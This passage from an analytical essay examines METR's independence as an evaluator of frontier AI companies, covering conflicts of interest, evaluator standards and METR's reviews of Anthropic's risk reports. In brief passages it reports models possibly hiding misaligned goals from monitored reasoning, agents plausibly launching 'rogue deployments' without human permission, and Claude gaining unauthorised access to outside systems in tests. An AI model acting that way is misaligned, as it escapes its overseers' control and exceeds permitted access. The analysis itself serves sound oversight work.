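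The second case is worse because Cunningham had given up a job at OpenAI, whereas the other evaluator stood to gain from Anthropic's good opinion. Anthropic was also about to go public, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) presented METR's findings to the public as those of an independent monitoring group. In METR's favour, Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own assessment, which disclosed a conflict that AEF-1's question did not cover. But readers still have to guess how much to discount the findings, and many reasonable outsiders would presumably trust an assessment less if one of the evaluators might soon work for the company they had assessed.

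METR will keep facing this problem because it competes for researchers with AI companies, which can pay more. Under a rule that anyone in job talks with a company must stop working on assessments of that company, METR would be without some expertise for a few weeks or months, which seems a small loss.

Bak-Coleman finds two other gaps in AEF-1. It does not expressly stop a company's competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any equity the competitor holds in it. It also does not require disclosure when an evaluator's donors own stakes in AI companies. The two gaps are related in METR's case, because a donor with Anthropic shares could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI as well as from a favorable one on Anthropic. Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing future access, which may be true of any standard that companies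 are free to ignore.

AEF-1 lists minimum conditions, and METR's own policy goes further, so that policy may cover what AEF-1 omits. But a standard loses much of its value if evaluators can meet it while having conflicts of interest that a medical journal would make them declare. The simplest fix would be to add questions about past employment, job negotiations and donors' holdings.

### Rules that would go further

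In September 2026, more than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. The letter calls for evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with one, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings. METR appears to meet all three conditions. The signatories also want companies to admit several evaluators, let them publish their disagreements, and protect them from retaliation. They want evaluators to have funding they can rely on even after an unflattering report.

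Having several evaluators would do more to address concerns about METR's ties than further disclosure would. If METR and an evaluator with different donors and friends reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, readers would have less reason to care who works at Constellation. The benefit shrinks if the second evaluator comes from the same social circle. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce.

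METR could use experts with ties to the companies without letting them decide the result, as some medical panels do. Under rules that Bak-Coleman cites from two American heart associations, a panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. At METR, someone who recently worked at OpenAI could explain how the company's monitoring works, and colleagues without that history could judge whether it is good enough. This would be a little inconvenient, but it would address much of the worry about a shortage of experts.

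The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a larger change, a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Companies now either evaluate their own systems or select the outsiders who do. A clearinghouse could free METR from relying on donors who own AI shares and make it harder for companies to favour agreeable evaluators. It would do less about the influence of friendships and job offers, since it would presumably have to accredit many of the same people.

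## What METR's assessments of 2025 and 2026 show

If METR is too fond of RSPs or too close to the companies, its published work should show signs of it. A critic would expect METR to endorse companies' conclusions, soften its criticisms once the companies have read them, accept redactions without complaint, and blame a company's execution rather than the design of RSPs, even when companies weaken their policies. A defender would expect METR to name specific errors, stick to its findings, tell readers what it had to leave out, and say when the RSP approach isn't working.

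### The first review, October 2025

METR spent about ten weeks on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, an internal critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from earlier tests. METR also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to catch any misrepresentation. This was a good idea, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

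The checklist was still useful. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning that people check. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It rated sixteen of Anthropic's claims, agreeing with fourteen and mostly agreeing with the other two. It raised three issues it called significant, including that the model might have misaligned goals without ever stating them in its reasoning, but found nothing it thought severe enough to change the conclusion.

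An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. METR wrote that the published risk report had dealt with many of the problems and that Anthropic had answered others in conversation, as one would hope from a review. A critic could still call the reduction softening. METR did not publish the earlier draft, so readers cannot tell which issues Anthropic fixed and which METR simply dropped.

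Anthropic also read METR's text before publication, because the two had a non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR understood, informally, that Anthropic was to check the text for confidential information, not to approve its conclusions.

### METR's harshest review

In 2026 METR began publishing two versions of some reviews, which largely solves the problem of the missing draft. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a revision it received on March 3, and released both reviews with an appendix on the differences. Readers could see what METR had objected to before Anthropic responded.

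METR did the same in May for the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate research and development, but this time its objections were much more serious. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the models, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that cannot yet fully automate research but greatly speeds it up.

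Anthropic planned changes to the public report, but in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. It also advised readers to rely on the original review.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but its own evaluations had since suggested that the model could not do this kind of work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. Academic referees often reject an argument but accept its conclusion, and it is not suspicious that METR did the same. METR relied partly on its own tests, which is a mild form of the self-review threat. But it also pointed out that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey, which METR would be very unlikely to have done if it were afraid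 to embarrass the company.

### Four companies and a silent exit

For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's findings were not reassuring for the companies. It concluded that AI agents inside them plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make such deployments highly robust against security measures, but METR expected the deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

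None of the companies had a right to approve the text. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before planned publication, then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This improved on earlier arrangements, some of which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

The companies had other ways to influence the result, however. Any participant could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR may have needed to offer this to get anyone to join, but readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. Participants could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to the reader.

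METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

That last admission is less damaging than it sounds, because a careful evaluator would leave out an indefensible claim anyway. The decision about comparisons is harder to excuse, since ranking the four companies would have put pressure on the one doing worst.

 

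This is the best evidence of softening in these assessments, and it supports the objection about dependence more than the one about design. METR held back to preserve its relationships with companies, and nothing suggests it did so to protect RSPs. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right as long as access is voluntary.

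### A veto that Anthropic did not use

Anthropic had more formal control over the review of October 20, 2026, which dealt with misalignment and which Jurkovic and colleagues described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of it or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions during the publication review. METR did make minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording and clarity.

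These terms were worse than those of the *Frontier Risk Report* five months earlier, so companies' control over METR's text has not declined steadily. METR had taken on the review before Anthropic announced its new access arrangements, and it expected different terms in the future.

A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they are writing. If a company does veto a review, withdraws from a pilot or persuades METR to drop a claim, outsiders will probably never hear of it. METR's published criticisms therefore show that it sometimes criticises companies, but outsiders cannot tell how often it decided not to.

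Some of the benefits are hard to see as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. It might have found this incident eventually, but preparing for an outside evaluator seems to have helped.

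### The two publications of November 5

The November assessments resulted from the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced in October. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see this information instead, and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Besides METR, Anthropic was working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

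According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

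METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Both figures are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny reported that METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of improvement were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Different ways of analysing the test scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

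Readers can do little to narrow this range themselves. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and did so at the top of the assessment, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

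METR's best answer to its critics is Cotra's proposal that evaluators publish their evidence, and the redactions weaken that answer. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable. Readers had to rely on METR's judgement, and one of the people making that judgement was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

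The other publication that day reviewed Anthropic's account of automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which concerned a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI below that threshold in its public report that August.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two, and it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two", which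 an evaluator unwilling to criticize Anthropic would have let pass.

It is harder to say whether METR's main estimate was good or bad news for Anthropic. It undermined the company's claim to be below its threshold, but a company about to sell shares might not mind investors hearing that its products are improving twice as fast. As Brinsa pointed out, Anthropic's chief executive had named the acceleration as a leading concern in September, so METR was reporting something the company had already acknowledged.

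In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk under review was low. It may have been right each time. But it was fairly easy to be independent in these cases, because METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning without telling it to stop doing anything. There is no known case yet of METR concluding that a risk is high while the company insists that it is low.

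### Voluntary access and required audits

Anthropic's new terms let it redact non-public information from METR's reports but not veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the research company Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

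Both companies can presumably decline to renew these arrangements. Illinois will remove some of that freedom in 2028, when large frontier developers must begin annual independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the requirement as the first of its kind in a US state. A legal duty should make an assessor less afraid of losing access altogether, but a company could still choose a friendlier auditor the following year.

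### Whether METR spares RSPs

In its reviews, METR mostly criticises Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe, and says much less about whether RSPs are a good idea. This is weak evidence of bias, even though a critic of METR's independence would expect it, because a review of a risk report is not an obvious place to reconsider the whole approach.

In January 2025, METR also argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing models before public deployment was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. This argument counts against policies that concentrate on public releases, but not against the 2023 design, which also covered internal use.

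Cotra went further in September 2026, writing in a personal capacity that no company was making public safety claims that covered all the important questions about loss of control. Cotra added that durably reducing the risk would probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. This is a severe judgement on what companies had achieved in three years of writing safety policies. It does not quite repudiate RSPs, because ARC Evals had never expected voluntary commitments to be enough.

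In its November findings, METR published evidence that people can use against its own idea, and that may count against the design of RSPs more than anything its staff have written about it. An RSP works only if somebody can tell when a model has passed a limit, yet after eleven weeks with unusually good access, METR could say only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold. If a limit is this hard to measure, a company can pass it without noticing, or pass it knowingly with little risk of being contradicted. A defender of RSPs could fairly reply that an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

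There is less evidence about how METR reacts when companies rewrite their policies. METR's list of updates includes no review of the RSP that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, even though Anthropic had moved away from the design ARC Evals had promoted. The list does not cover everything METR staff say in interviews or shorter notes, so they may have commented on it there. But a formal review would have been a good test of whether METR would criticise a policy descended from its own work.

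Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. METR's history with RSPs would matter more for judging whether Anthropic had put the new threshold in the right place than for judging whether its models had crossed it.

METR collects companies' policies and describes what they have in common, but does not grade them, although it rated Anthropic's individual safety claims in October 2025. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that had no part in designing RSPs, rates how well companies manage risk. This division of labour is sensible by the standards of the auditing profession, but without METR grades to compare with SaferAI's, nobody can check whether METR would have been more lenient.
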